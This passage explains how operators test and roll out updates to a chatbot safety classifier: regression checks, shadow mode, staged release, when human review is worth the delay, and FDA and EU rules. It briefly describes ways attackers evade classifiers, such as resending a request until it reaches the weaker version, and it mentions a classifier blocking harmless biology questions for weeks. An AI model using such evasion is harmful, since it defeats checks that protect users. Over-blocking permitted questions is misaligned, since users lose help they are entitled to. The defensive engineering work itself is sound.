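Nothing like this happened in the six published rounds. On the test sets built from Sangfor's own traffic, the largest fall on an earlier threat in any release was 0.8 points. Scores varied more on the published classical Chinese attack that Sangfor reproduced. F1 on that set fell from 97.3 after the third round to 94.6 and then 93.1, so the miss rate rose from about 5% to 13% in two releases. The rule would have allowed both falls even if it had covered this set. The score had also been lower in the first two rounds, so this may be random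 variation rather than a lasting decline.

A new drug may win approval because it is not much worse than an existing one, and then become the standard for the next. Drugs can get gradually worse this way, which regulators call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that accuracy regularly deteriorated under approval policies that didn't limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies that limited this rate kept the deterioration under control while still approving most useful updates.

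The simplest fix for SESG would be to require a minimum score of 95 on every earlier threat, as Sangfor already does for each version's new threat. All six published versions would have passed. Sangfor could instead compare each candidate with the best earlier version, as Ghiani and colleagues do when they measure forgetting. But the best score is often partly due to luck, so this standard would become harder to meet over time even if the classifier stayed equally good.

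### Trying an update on live traffic

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. The new version first runs in shadow mode, then decides for a small share of users, and finally takes over while staff monitor it and keep the old version ready to restore. Uber follows this sequence. These stages reveal excessive blocking much sooner than missed harm.

A service might handle ten million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful. If its old classifier blocks 900 of the harmful exchanges and 5,000 harmless ones, it blocks 5,900 in all.

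In shadow mode, where only the old version can block anything, the operator can count the extra blocks the new version would make. It can also list the exchanges that the old version blocks and the new one would allow. If there are 500 of these a day, one person can read them all in about eight hours and separate corrected mistakes from new misses. If the operator shadows only 1% of traffic to save money, the list shrinks to about five a day and a rare regression may not appear for weeks.

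Shadow mode can't reveal harm that both versions miss. It may also fail to show that the new version no longer catches an old attack, because attackers may have stopped using that attack once the old version blocked it. The frozen test set has to cover such attacks.

In a partial release, the new version makes real decisions for some users, so staff can see whether those users complain, rephrase their requests or wait longer for answers. If users send 1,000 harmful requests a day and the new version misses 20% of them instead of 10%, a full release lets through 100 more a day, but a release to 1% of users lets through about one more.

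Releasing an update to only a small group limits the harm it can do, but also makes that harm hard to detect, because only about ten harmful requests a day would come from the group. Even if staff could recognise every miss, they would need about 100 harmful requests, or ten days of traffic, to distinguish the two versions' miss rates reliably. The operator should assign each account to one version, because otherwise an attacker could resend a request until it reached the weaker one. An attacker with many accounts could still try both.

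After full release, a doubling of wrong blocks would stand out within the first hour, since the old version makes about 208 an hour. A drop in detection can go almost unnoticed. If the classifier used to catch ten weapons requests a day and now catches five, the daily total of blocks falls from 5,900 to 5,895, while chance alone typically moves it by about 77. Separate counts for each category would show the drop within a week or two, but the same drop could mean that fewer people were asking about weapons. The operator can rule out that explanation by regularly sending known attacks through the live system. These tests also catch simple faults, such as a wrongly set threshold.

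Rolling back to the old version stops further damage, but only after someone has noticed the problem. It also brings back the weakness that the update fixed. The operator can't take back harmful answers, though users who were wrongly refused can ask again. If the update's main fault is that it misses harmful content that the old version caught, running both versions together is safer than restoring the old one alone.

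### The cost of waiting

Attacks continue while staff review an update. SESG takes about 16 hours to prepare an ordinary update, so an extra day of review would raise the total to about 40 hours.

If the harms are equally serious, waiting for approval prevents more harm than it causes when

*p* × *L* > *a* × *d*,

where *p* is the chance that reviewers stop a bad update that the automatic tests had passed, *L* is the number of harmful requests such an update would let through before anyone noticed, *a* is the number of attacks per day that the update would stop, and *d* is the delay in days.

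Suppose an attack gets through 200 times a day and review takes one day. A bad update would let through 100 extra harmful requests a day for 20 days, or 2,000 in all. Waiting is worthwhile if reviewers would stop such an update more than one time in ten. If the attack instead gets through 2,000 times a day, the operator should release the update at once. If the attack yields insults but a bad update might let through weapons advice, the operator should wait even if reviewers would stop such an update much less often.

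Faster detection of bad updates also strengthens the case for automatic release. If staff would notice the extra misses after two days, *L* falls to 200, and waiting a day does at least as much harm as it prevents. But monitoring mainly speeds up the detection of wrong blocks, so it is safer to automate updates that only add blocks than updates that allow previously blocked requests.

For example, an operator might automatically block close copies of a newly discovered jailbreak, provided this adds no more than 500 blocks a day. The rule expires after three days unless someone confirms it. Without the daily limit, an attacker could trick the system into blocking large numbers of harmless requests. Retraining changes verdicts in both directions, so a retrained classifier rarely meets the condition of only adding blocks unless the operator runs it together with the old version.

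A person should approve changes that loosen the classifier or redefine what counts as harmful. Delaying such a change can leave harmless questions blocked, as happened for weeks with Anthropic's biology classifier, but a mistake could let through dangerous answers that monitoring might never detect.

### Rules for products that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers make planned changes to an approved AI medical device without a new application for each one. The manufacturer must submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA must accept it. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) says the plan should list the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

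The FDA introduced the idea of predetermined change control plans in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The guidance covers AI software functions in medical devices under all three of the FDA's main approval routes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new submission.

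These rules don't apply to an ordinary chatbot's safety classifier, but an operator could take the same approach. Its plan might permit automatic retraining on new wordings of harms the policy already forbids, set a minimum score for every earlier threat, and limit the number of extra blocks. A new category of harm or a looser rule would need fresh approval. SIFT's settings already specify the critical categories, the frozen test set and the conditions for retraining. The main difference is that the company using SIFT writes and approves its own settings, while the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan.

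Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. If such a system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. A classifier that retrains on its own outputs creates a similar risk. A general chatbot's safety classifier would not normally count as high-risk, but the article might apply if the classifier were part of a high-risk system.

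The requirement is law but does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15 doesn't specify how often a provider may update such a system or who must approve each new version.
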